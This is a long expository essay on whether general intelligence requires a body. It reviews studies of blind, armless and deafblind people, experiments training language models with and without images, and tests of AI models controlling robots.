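The philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He imagined a blind person who is told that marigolds are yellow and thinks "yellow" refers to their texture. Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has tested what people born blind know about things they have never seen.

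In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers correlated the two groups' sortings, where a correlation of 1 meant that both groups put the same animals together equally often. They also scored how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, based on how much those people used the same few labels.

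| Feature of the animals | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words (higher is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest of the three to describe. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, reasoning, for example, that a bat has the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird. Colour is hard to infer this way because closely related animals often differ in colour.

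The inferences are incomplete. Only the sighted participants grouped elephants, hippos, rhinos and pigs together by skin, apart from other land mammals. When the participants ranked animals by size, the two groups' average rankings were nearly identical. But individual blind participants agreed with a separate group of sighted people only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for individual sighted participants. The blind participants also found the animals less familiar, so some of the difference may reflect how much they had heard or read about them.

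Colour knowledge shows the same mixture. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from early in life judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. In another experiment from Bedny's group, 20 blind adults were less likely than 20 sighted adults to know the colour of a given thing, such as a banana. But they were just as good at judging whether two things of the same kind would share a colour, and they knew that this is more likely for natural things than for manufactured ones. Barratt, describing this work for the British Psychological Society, notes that blind people could make such inferences about new objects from their category alone.

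A more recent study by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours 60 manufactured objects were likely to have. The blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, against 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups gave more colours to objects whose purpose calls for them, but they reached similar answers from different evidence. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention, whereas a sighted participant mentioned the colourful books at home.

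Brain imaging suggests that people may store these two kinds of knowledge in different places. In 2020 the neuroscientist Yanchao Bi and colleagues scanned blind and sighted people while they thought about the colours of familiar objects. A region near the front of the left temporal lobe held information about these colours in both groups. Other regions, including some that respond to seen colours, held it only in sighted people. Bi and colleagues concluded that the brain has at least two stores of knowledge about objects, one derived from the senses and another from language and reasoning. This would explain how a blind person can know that roses are red without the knowledge a sighted person gets from looking at one. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that, in people born blind, parts of the brain still specialise in living things, even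 though blind people judge the similarity of birds differently from sighted people.

These findings are strong evidence against the idea that each concept needs its own sense, but they are compatible with grounding, because blind people can still touch, hear and move. Blind people may learn visual words the way Harnad described for "zebra", from other words they have grounded through touch and sound. His theory has more difficulty explaining how blind adults know a good deal about how colours relate to one another, because colour has no equivalent in touch or sound.

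### People born without arms

Some neurons in a monkey's brain fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform the same action. After discovering these "mirror neurons", Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed that we understand what other people are doing by simulating their actions in our own motor system. If this simulation were necessary, someone born without arms should find it hard to recognise what other people do with theirs.

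Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested whether people need motor simulation to recognise actions by studying five people born without fully developed arms. The participants watched silent video clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. The clips started at a third of a second and gradually got longer. All five needed no more of the clip to recognise the action than people with arms did. In a harder test, the actor was reduced to 12 moving dots on the head and main joints. Three of the five were worse at recognising arm actions than leg actions, compared with the controls, but the other two were not. Vannuscorps and Caramazza took those two as proof that vision alone can be enough to recognise actions, even in extreme conditions.

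They later changed their minds about the dots. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three people, for a total of eight, and compared them with 27 controls. The mimed actions again caused no difficulty. With the dots, the seven participants who had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the controls, but did as well as the controls on leg actions. The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the controls on both. The eight participants recognised almost all of the same arm actions in ordinary videos.

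Vannuscorps and Caramazza therefore think that imitation is a backup that helps when what a person sees is unfamiliar or incomplete. The evidence supports this better than either extreme. But "born without arms" describes the group loosely, since only three of the eight had no trace of an upper limb and one had working hands attached near the shoulders. The participants may also have developed unusually good vision to compensate. That would matter for understanding the typical brain, but less for understanding what intelligence requires, because any other way that works shows that the usual way isn't necessary.

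Another case casts doubt on some of the evidence for silent imitation. People take longer to decide whether a picture shows a left or a right hand when the pictured hand is in a position that would be awkward for their own. Psychologists had taken this delay as evidence that people imagine moving their own hand. But *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports the same delay in a man born without arms, who was as fast and accurate as the controls. He had never moved a hand or felt a phantom one, so the delay cannot depend on the processes that control hand movements.

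Losing movement later in life also does limited damage. According to *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury*, people paralysed from the waist down recognise the sounds of leg actions as well as other people do, though earlier studies found that such patients were worse at recognising human movement from moving dots. One patient whose motor areas wasted away over three years became worse at performing actions but not at recognising them. Because these patients had years of ordinary movement behind them, their cases test whether thinking consists partly of bodily processes, but not whether a body was needed to develop the ability.

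### Severe motor impairment and deafblindness

People born without arms can still walk, and many become very skilful with their feet, but children with severe motor disease have much less opportunity to act. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and children with the more serious forms never walk. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with the disease. Their average IQ was about 110, slightly above that of their healthy siblings and of unrelated controls. The sample included milder cases, so this average includes children who had been able to walk.

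This is stronger evidence than the kitten experiments against a need for walking and handling objects, because it measures general intelligence directly. It is also easier to interpret than evidence from cerebral palsy, where the injury that impairs movement often affects other parts of the brain. But even a child who cannot sit up can usually look where they choose, make sounds and get an adult to fetch things, so they get plenty of feedback from the world despite having little ability to move objects themselves. Ma and Narayanan's proposed internet agent would be in a roughly similar position, with a human helper to act for it.

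Touch can be enough to acquire a full human language after someone loses sight and hearing, the two senses that carry most human communication. Helen Keller became deaf and blind at 19 months. She was almost seven when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand, and she went on to graduate from Radcliffe College in 1904 and write several books. Laura Bridgman, who lost her sight and hearing at about two, had learned to read and write by touch half a century earlier. These cases make it hard to argue, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun does, that human-level intelligence needs as much data as children take in through sight.

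Neither woman started from nothing, though. Keller recalled that she had begun to speak before her illness and kept making a sound for "water" after she lost her other words. She also had touch, smell, taste and full use of her limbs. People deafblind from birth would be a cleaner test, but one well-known cause, rubella during pregnancy, can also damage the brain. If a child affected by rubella doesn't learn language, it is hard to tell whether the missing senses or brain damage is responsible.

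### Whether understanding words uses the motor system

Other research looks for the body's influence on thought in people with ordinary senses and limbs. When someone reads a word such as "kick", brain areas involved in movement become active. Kremelberg, in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, takes findings like this as strong evidence that advanced thought needs a body, and says this evidence "likely applies to all agents", including machines.

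The best-known behavioural evidence is the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. Participants read sentences such as "Art handed you the pen", which describes movement towards the reader, or "You handed Art the pen", which describes movement away. They indicated that a sentence made sense by moving a hand towards or away from themselves to press a button. In one experiment with 35 people, responses were faster when the two directions matched, an effect of 155 milliseconds, or about 9 per cent of the average response time. The usual explanation was that understanding the sentence had already prepared the matching movement.

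Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, repeated a version of this experiment in 18 laboratories. Both of the original researchers, Kaschak and Glenberg, helped to design the new test. Before analysing the data, the team decided that an effect below 2.5 per cent would be too small to matter. They played the sentences through headphones and measured how long each person took to lift a finger from the starting key. After exclusions, they had results from 1,278 people. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect. Among the 903 native English speakers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect ran from about −0.6 to 0.4 per cent, which rules out anything close to the original 9 per cent. The interval for the 375 non-native speakers was wider but also within the range the team had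 called negligible.

Morey and colleagues urge caution in interpreting their result. They tested only one version of one task, and other evidence for the motor system's role comes from brain imaging and from different experiments, such as those in which people rotate a hand or form a particular grip. This is a fair defence of the general theory, but those other behavioural effects remain uncertain until someone tests them on the same scale. In eight of nine earlier experiments, the psychologist Megan Papesh had already failed to produce the effect that Morey and colleagues tested.

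*Reflections on Gregory Hickok's The myth of mirror neurons* accepts that mirror neurons are not the basis of understanding actions but argues that critics go too far when they deny the motor system any significant role. The dot experiments with people born without arms support this moderate position, but not the claim that understanding an action is impossible without a motor system that has performed it.

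Brain imaging does not show whether motor areas help a person understand a word or become active only after the person has understood it. Researchers can interfere with these areas using magnetic pulses, but the results have been contradictory, and the pulses also affect connected areas. In *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations* (2019), Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested two people born with severely reduced arms on verbs for actions they had performed, such as writing, and actions they had never performed, such as shovelling. The participants had to decide as quickly as possible whether each verb was concrete or abstract. Compared with 20 controls who had performed all of the actions, the two participants showed no detectable advantage for verbs they knew from experience.

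With only two people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Deciding that "shovel" is concrete is also much easier than spotting what is wrong with someone's shovelling technique, where experience would probably help. But Kremelberg's conclusion requires far more than a small effect. Even if the motor system regularly helped people understand verbs, that would not show that a person without that help could not understand them, let alone that a machine could not.

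### What a machine could lack that no human has lacked

Almost no single sense or kind of movement seems necessary for general intelligence. People who lacked sight, hearing, arms or the ability to walk have developed sophisticated thought, and Keller did so after losing both sight and hearing. These cases rule out the claim that intelligence requires a particular sense or limb, but it may still require at least one working sense and some way of acting. No one is known to have lacked every sense from birth, so Chalmers's pure thinker has no known human counterpart. A newborn in that condition would have no way to communicate even if it could think.

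Every person and animal in these studies had a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution in creatures that sensed and moved, and the same would be true of any new patient. A child born blind may get by on relatively little experience because the brain comes prepared to divide the world into objects, animals and people. The brain's specialisation for living things in people born blind is consistent with this. A neural network starts training without that inheritance, so it might need much more experience than a blind child does, or it might get the equivalent from an enormous amount of text. Blind people learn some of what they know about appearance from the language of sighted people, so language can partly make up for a missing sense. Human cases cannot show how well this would work for a learner with no senses.

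Hauptman and colleagues also gave their questions about colours to a version of GPT-4 that received only text. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people, which was lower than the agreement between the two human groups. Like the people, it gave more colours to objects that need them. But when the researchers compared pairs of objects of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, the differences in GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of blind people (0.6) but not reliably with those of sighted people (0.23). This would be expected if GPT-4 and blind people had both learned about colour from language. Hauptman and colleagues describe the model as trained exclusively on text, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so a firmer test needs models whose training the experimenters control.

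## Training experiments with language models that have and have not seen images

Experimenters can control a language model's training data far more tightly than anyone could control a child's upbringing. They can train one model on text alone and another on the same text plus pictures, then give both the same written questions. The comparison mainly tests whether a machine's symbols need grounding in the senses. It is a weaker test of the need for a body, because a model trained on millions of pictures still can't move or touch anything.

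### What text alone conveys

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether language models trained only on text represent colour words as more similar when the colours look more alike to people. They partly did, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. A year later Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model from OpenAI, small grids typed out as text, with a few examples of what direction words meant on them. The largest version could often use direction words that were missing from the examples, even after Patel and Pavlick rotated the grids so that "north" no longer pointed up. The model had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to work out which way they pointed on a grid. This resembles Harnad's idea that a few grounded words can support many others, except that here the grid was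 also text.

In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), Xu, Peng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 English words on 18 scales, using the instructions that human raters had received. Some scales concerned emotion, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or through movements of each part of the body.

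The models' ratings matched people's well, except on the senses and movement. The median correlation with average human ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 across the scales for emotion, for qualities such as size and excitement, and for how easy a thing is to picture. It was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4 across the sensory and movement scales. Both models' correlations exceeded 0.9 for pleasantness but were only 0.38 and 0.58 for movements of the foot and leg. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 reports the same overall pattern.

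An average over many raters is a demanding standard because individual people disagree. When Xu and colleagues compared single runs of a model with single people, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as well as another person would on vision, touch, taste and hand movements, but less well on hearing, smell and movements of the leg, torso, head and mouth.

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and its lead over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision. Xu and colleagues suggest that the images were responsible, but the evidence is weak because the two models also differ in ways OpenAI has not disclosed. The correlation with human ratings of how easy a thing is to picture rose from 0.26 to 0.91. A jump that large may mean that GPT-3.5 misinterpreted the question, since people can tell from reading alone that a hammer is easier to picture than a theory.

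Ratings focus a model on one quality at a time. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested what models mention when they aren't directed to a particular quality. It repeated two experiments in which people had listed whatever came to mind for abstract words. For "art", for example, someone might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. In one experiment, 21 models each gave four answers for each of 293 nouns, and another model sorted the answers into four kinds: sensation and movement, emotion and other internal states, social life, and word association.

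Chlapanis and colleagues then measured whether each kind of answer came up for the same words in models as in people. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, while they estimate that the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. In the other experiment, which used a different list of 235 abstract words and different categories, the figures were 0.37 and 0.92. Models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. Larger models were no more humanlike, and models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people.

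This gap is large, but it isn't good evidence that models need images. Several of the 21 models had trained on images, and Chlapanis and colleagues found that multimodal training did not close the gap. They also had the models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, and the best model's correlation with people's ratings came within about 0.1 of the correlation between people. So the models have most of the relevant information but use it differently when they answer freely. In two of Google's open Gemma 3 models, the researchers found internal features that track sensory or social content, and strengthening a feature made the model list more properties of that kind. It is unclear why listing unusual associations for "justice" should count against a machine's ability, since it would not make a person less intelligent.

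### Visual abilities that come from reading

A text-only model cannot process pictures, but engineers can add a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. With a fairly small amount of further training, the combined system can answer questions about pictures. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much of this ability comes from the earlier training on text, through over 100 controlled experiments on models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

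The standard experiment used models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of a different kind of text. Each model then got the same vision encoder and the same training on pictures, and took the same 16 standard tests. Any difference in the scores therefore came from the kind of text used to train the model.

Han and colleagues trained sixteen models, each on a single kind of text, such as law, food, biology or computer code. On the tests that rely most on counting, spatial layout and visual puzzles, the best models were trained on code, mathematics or academic writing, or on text full of visual description, such as writing about art or food. The researchers then mixed reasoning-heavy text and visual description in different proportions. Scores kept rising until reasoning-heavy text made up about three-quarters of the mix. Visual description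 helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. In a finer search, the best blend had about 60 per cent reasoning-heavy text and 15 per cent visual description. It scored 32.7 per cent on average and the worst scored 30.7, so the choice among these blends made only a modest difference.

Han and colleagues conclude that training on text helps a model with pictures in two fairly separate ways. It improves reasoning, and this benefit was much the same with three different vision encoders. It also helps with perception, such as recognising objects or reading signs, but this benefit came mostly from varied web text and depended more on the encoder. When they removed the perception examples from the picture training, perception scores fell more than the others. Reasoning about pictures thus seems to depend largely on training on text, while recognising what is in them depends more on training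 on pictures.

The models had all been given pictures before these tests, so the results show that reading prepares a model to see, but not that text can replace sight. Some of the scores may also overstate the models' visual ability. Han and colleagues show that a model can learn to answer some picture questions from the wording alone. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, reports a related problem it calls "vision laziness". Models that first see pictures late in training rely on what they learned from language and use the picture less than models that had pictures from the start.

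### Adding images while keeping the text the same

Experimenters can isolate the effect of images better by training models on the same amount of text than by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. They train one model on text alone and others on the same number of text tokens plus some image data, with the same architecture and settings. They then test all the models on questions that contain only words. If the models trained with images do better, the reason cannot be that they read more ordinary text.

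In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan, LeCun and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University argue that text is a "lossy compression of reality" that leaves out much of the world's physics and geometry. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video, captioned pictures or a mixture. They then measured each model's perplexity, which is lower the better the model predicts text it has not seen before.

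The model trained on text and uncaptioned video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model. Adding captioned pictures worsened prediction the most, though not by much. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the captions, because captions read differently from ordinary web text and the sets that differed more from it worsened prediction more. On a separate collection of notes that was less like the training text, every mixture did worse relative to the text-only model than it had on web text.

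Tong and colleagues found that training on text improved models' performance on visual tasks more than training on images improved their performance on language tasks. When they kept the image data fixed and added text, the models became better at drawing pictures from descriptions. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of ordinary text also answered picture questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures.

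*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that adding language also improves a model's predictions of images that have no description, so better drawing from descriptions may not simply reflect a better understanding of the descriptions. The researchers kept the image data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Scores rose on every type of picture question, most of all on those that required knowledge or reading a chart. When they instead kept the text at 50 billion tokens and added captioned pictures, language scores fell slightly.

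Images may help so little with text partly because what a network learns in one task does not automatically carry over to another. The same researchers built a world of simple coloured shapes and removed every mention of yellow from the questions and captions, while still training the model to draw yellow objects on request. The model learned to draw them but could not answer questions about yellow. A person who could pick out a yellow crayon when asked would not normally need separate lessons to say which object was yellow. The model later learned to answer the questions faster than one that had never encountered the colour, so learning to draw yellow objects had helped.

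Small gains are also hard to interpret, because an improvement after adding images does not by itself show that a model has grounded its words. In another experiment from the same study, training a model to generate pictures of a single flat colour lowered its perplexity on text by about 0.21, and random visual noise lowered it by 0.18. Natural photographs raised it by about 0.08. A picture of a single colour contains no information about the world, so its benefit must have come from some side effect of training on two tasks at once.

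### Spatial problems stated in words

If seeing images helps language models answer any written questions, questions about space are a likely place to find the benefit. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained each model on 250 billion text tokens and between zero and 75 billion tokens of captioned pictures and illustrated documents. The models came in six sizes, the largest using 3 billion parameters at a time. They took 16 text tests covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, one of which has questions about mazes and maps described entirely in words. The table compares the models that saw no pictures with those that saw the most.

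| Parameters in use | All 16 text tests, no images (%) | All 16 text tests, with images (%) | Mazes and maps in words, no images (%) | Mazes and maps in words, with images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 22.8 | 22.3 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| 128 million | 25.0 | 24.7 | 27.9 | 30.2 |
| 340 million | 30.4 | 30.2 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| 590 million | 33.6 | 34.3 | 29.9 | 38.9 |
| 874 million | 37.3 | 36.7 | 32.7 | 33.1 |
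| 3 billion | 44.8 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 41.4 |

Models trained with and without images have nearly the same overall average at every size. On mazes and maps, the models trained with images scored higher at five of the six sizes. Wu and colleagues say this advantage grows with model size, but their figures don't show a steady trend. It was nine points at 590 million parameters and almost nothing at 874 million. Scores also fluctuated during training. The largest text-only model scored 40.3 per cent on mazes and maps shortly before finishing at 36.0, so most of the final gap could have arisen because training happened to stop when its score was low.

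Training on pictures also takes computing power that developers could have used for text. Wu and colleagues estimate that a model with the largest share of image data needs about 17 per cent more computation in total to predict text as well as a text-only model does. If developers only wanted good performance on ordinary written tasks, adding pictures would be inefficient.

The design is also ambiguous because the models with pictures trained for longer overall and read the captions, which often describe where things are. A few months later, several of the same researchers, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the technology company Tencent, removed this problem in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained pairs of models on identical text, captions included, in the same order. One model in each pair saw the pictures. For the other, they replaced every piece of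 every picture with the same blank filler, so the sequences had the same length and only the visual content was missing.

The two models in each pair predicted ordinary text almost equally well, differing by at most about 0.13 per cent. When text accompanied pictures, the models that could see the pictures predicted it better, and their advantage grew from about 3 to 8 per cent as the researchers used more computation. Average scores on 15 general language tests were also close.

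The researchers then gave the models 15 text-only tests of spatial reasoning. At the largest size, the model that had seen pictures scored 44.3 per cent and the model with blanks scored 39.9. The advantage appeared at five of the six sizes, though it did not grow steadily. It was most consistent in tasks that involved tracking where things are, following a route or planning a series of moves. For geometry, physical common sense and simple spatial relations, the advantage averaged close to zero over training.

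The planning tasks included Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The model that had seen pictures solved 27.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 21.0 per cent for the model with blanks. The model with blanks more often gave a legal series of moves that stopped too early, while the model with pictures more often broke a rule, typically by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it. This doesn't prove that the model with pictures understood the rule less well, because a longer plan has more opportunities to break a rule, but it clearly hadn't learned to follow the rule reliably from millions of pictures.

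These experiments are the best available evidence that sight improves some thinking in words, and two designs with different weaknesses support that conclusion. But the evidence comes from overlapping teams that used the same amounts of data and similar models, and Wu and colleagues did not repeat the training from different random starting points. The effect is also small compared with the gains from more text and larger models. The models with blanks, which saw nothing, improved from 15.1 per cent on the spatial tests at the smallest size to 39.9 per cent at the largest.

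Chalmers expects that pictures would not help a powerful model answer questions in words if it already had the same information. These results neither confirm nor refute that, because the models are small by current standards and the ones with pictures had information about layout that the text did not contain. In practice, pictures remain the easier way to supply that information.

### Removing a visual direction from a trained model

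Test scores do not show whether a model uses what it learned from pictures when it reads. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tried to find out by interfering with models as they worked. As a language model processes text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, *h*, which can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged these positions for text and for images and took the line between the two averages as a direction, *v*, with length one. They then gave the model written problems and changed its internal state as it read:

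*h* ← *h* − α(*h*·*v*)*v*

The term *h*·*v* measures how far the state extends along the direction. Subtracting that part with α set to 1 removes it completely, and smaller values of α remove only some of it. The model is given no pictures during the test. If a direction separates pictures from words but the model doesn't use it to understand text, removing it should do little harm.

In Chameleon-7B, a multimodal model from Meta, removing the direction cut accuracy by 27.6 points on a task that involves working out where written navigation instructions lead, but raised accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions by 5.6 points. None of the 101 random directions the researchers tried had a comparable effect, so general damage to the model is not a good explanation. They tested ten multimodal models from six families. In nine, removing the direction selectively harmed tasks like the navigation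 task. The tenth showed a similar effect only when they calculated the direction differently. The damage also extended to written versions of mental rotation and paper folding.

It is harder to tell whether the pictures created this dependence. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues removed the same visual direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a similar architecture, and accuracy on written directions fell by only 2 points. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, and there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to arrange their internal states in the same way. Chameleon's visual direction may therefore be no more meaningful inside LLaMA than a random one.

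The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, allow a better comparison because the multimodal versions were developed from text-only ones. Removing the direction from the text-only versions already hurt spatial tasks more than logic tasks, by about 18 to 34 points. Zhang and colleagues accept that multimodal training strengthened something that was already there. In one Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, the removal hardly affected the task with written directions and instead hurt performance on a task about the colours of objects. The direction therefore seems to represent different things in different models.

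Even where images did create the dependence, that would not show that a model needs them. Someone who learned arithmetic on an abacus might add badly if they could no longer imagine one, but other people add well without ever having used an abacus. The experiment is good evidence that multimodal models use part of their visual machinery when they read about space, but only the matched-budget comparisons show how much that machinery improves their performance.

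### Training on as many words as a child hears

All of these models read far more than any person could. Images might matter more to a learner with little text, just as a child's senses might explain how children learn language from so few words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while developers typically train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. BabyLM is a competition to train the best model on a child-sized dataset of 10 million or 100 million words, drawn largely from speech, children's books and subtitles.

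In the first round in 2023, one category also allowed unlimited non-language data, such as pictures and sound. Few teams explored this, and Warstadt and colleagues list multimodal training among the approaches that later rounds should encourage. The best entry relied on a better architecture and outperformed Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words, on the competition's tests of grammar and language understanding. On such tests, models can therefore make up much of the difference in data without pictures, although the tests cover only part of what a child learns from language.

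The second round, in 2024, provided captioned pictures and had a separate category for models that used them. No entry in that category beat the organisers' baseline models. This shows that pictures are hard to use well at this scale, but it doesn't prove that they are useless, since the baselines were trained on pictures too.

A more direct experiment by Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas, also from 2024, found that pictures helped models learn the meanings of words almost only when there was very little text. What the models learned from the surrounding words sometimes cancelled out the benefit. Pictures and text seem to supply much of the same information about common words, so pictures add little once there is enough text. This fits what people born blind know about appearance.

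### What pictures leave out

The most serious objection to these experiments is that looking at captioned pictures is a poor substitute for having senses. A child chooses where to look, sees an object from several sides and finds out what happens when it falls, whereas a network receives unrelated photographs in an order chosen by someone else. The network is in a worse position than the kittens that were carried around in Held and Hein's experiment, which at least saw a continuous scene and could move their heads. Someone who believes that perception depends on action would expect pictures to add little, so they can accept nearly every result here without changing their mind.

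Experiments with video answer part of the objection. Tong and colleagues trained some models on recordings from moving robots to predict the next view from the previous views and the robot's movement. Adding general video improved these predictions more than adding further robot recordings did. In another test, models did about as well when robot recordings made up 1 per cent of their training data as when they made up much larger shares. Evidently, a model can learn a lot from video about how a scene changes with movement. But these models only predicted the results of movements that a robot had already made. They never tried actions to see what would happen, which Ma and Narayanan think an agent must do to learn about causes.

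The experiments therefore count against the claim that a model needs sensory input to do well on written tasks in general. They barely test the developmental version of the embodiment requirement. A fair test would train two models on the same text, have one of them also act in a real or simulated world during training, and then give both the same written problems. Studies of models that control robots mainly measure how well a model acts, and few of them check whether acting has made it better at anything else.

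Another objection is that text-only models depend indirectly on human bodies. People with eyes and hands wrote nearly all of the models' training text, and it contains facts about weight, distance and pain because somebody felt them. This is surely part of the reason that the models' ratings of how pleasant words are come so close to people's ratings. The success of a text-only model therefore does not show that intelligence could have arisen in a world where nothing had a body.

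But the embodiment requirement is that the system itself must have a body. If a machine can learn enough from people's experience, it doesn't need a body of its own, just as a historian doesn't need to have fought in a war. This would fail only where nobody has written the experience down, either because it is too ordinary to mention, such as learning why you can't pick up a block from under another one, or because nobody has had it yet.

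## Tests of general-purpose models controlling robots

A model that has read about plugs and seen pictures of them might still be unable to push one into a socket. Engineers can test this by connecting the model to a robot. In July 2026, the best general-purpose models rarely completed a task when they controlled a robot arm on their own. By October, one of them was outscoring the best robot policies on most simulated tests.

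### How a language model moves a robot

A robot policy turns camera images directly into movements. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an early one, RT-2, which Google researchers made in 2023. They took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 responded to a picture and an instruction with numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. A robot policy can therefore contain a language model, but it differs from a general-purpose model because its developers finished its training on recordings of robots at work.

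A general-purpose model receives camera images and readings from the robot's joints, and replies with a command, such as a new position for the gripper, or with a program that issues many commands. Ordinary control software then works out how far each joint has to turn. After the robot moves, the model receives new images and can correct a missed grasp or try another approach. In older systems, such as Google's SayCan from 2022, the language model only divided a job into steps, and separate software carried them out.

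In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that success depends as much on the robot and how the model is connected to it as on the model itself. They let models command a robot's movements directly, write a Python program to control it, train a new controller by trial and error, or supervise an existing policy. When models directly controlled a simulated arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, the best one, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5 per cent of attempts, and many never did.

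Every model did far better when it could accept, change or replace the movements that a robot policy proposed. But all of them did worse than the policy alone, and Mythos Preview in particular often overrode the policy when it was right. On three new tasks that the policy could never do by itself, the strongest models sometimes succeeded by supervising it.

Some failures came from poor information about where things were. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could move over the camera image to identify the object under it and find out how far away that object was. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the arm tasks from 6 to 32 per cent. When they replaced the images with written descriptions, older Claude models did better and two newer ones did slightly worse. The newer models were evidently getting details from the images that the descriptions left out. Chalmers's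 condition of equal information is therefore hard to meet in practice.

The models were even worse at tracking their own position. None of them could guide a real four-legged robot around a loop of office corridors. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot toward its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

In Project Fetch, another experiment with a robot dog, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 worked without human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks people had completed. These results are compatible because none of the Project Fetch tasks required the model to work out the robot's individual movements. The latest Claude models still struggled to make the robot move a beach ball precisely.

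### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Williams, it briefly ranked first on *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot policies on simulated and real robots.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of the model. The team, led by the Chinese company SenseTime, tested Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks. Where a benchmark provided demonstrations for training robot policies, Astra first studied them and wrote itself a package of notes, example movements and helper programs. The researchers froze this package before testing. They counted successes within each benchmark's usual step limit and, on most benchmarks, again within ten times that limit.

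| Simulated benchmark | What the robot does | Best published robot policy (%) | Astra, usual limit (%) | Astra, ten times the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ | Chains of tasks with one arm | 82.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO-PRO | One-arm tasks with altered scenes or instructions | 50.0 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| SIMPLE | Moving and handling objects with a humanoid | 92.5 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| DexJoCo | Tasks for hands with fingers | 40.3 | 78.2 | 87.3 |
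| RoboDojo | Two-armed tasks, some needing precision | 29.6 | 27.6 | 81.9 |
| Bench2Dex | Two-handed tasks for hands with fingers | 25.5 | 25.6 | 61.5 |
| LHPR-VLN | Long journeys with several stages | 2.4 | 25.4 | 28.9 |

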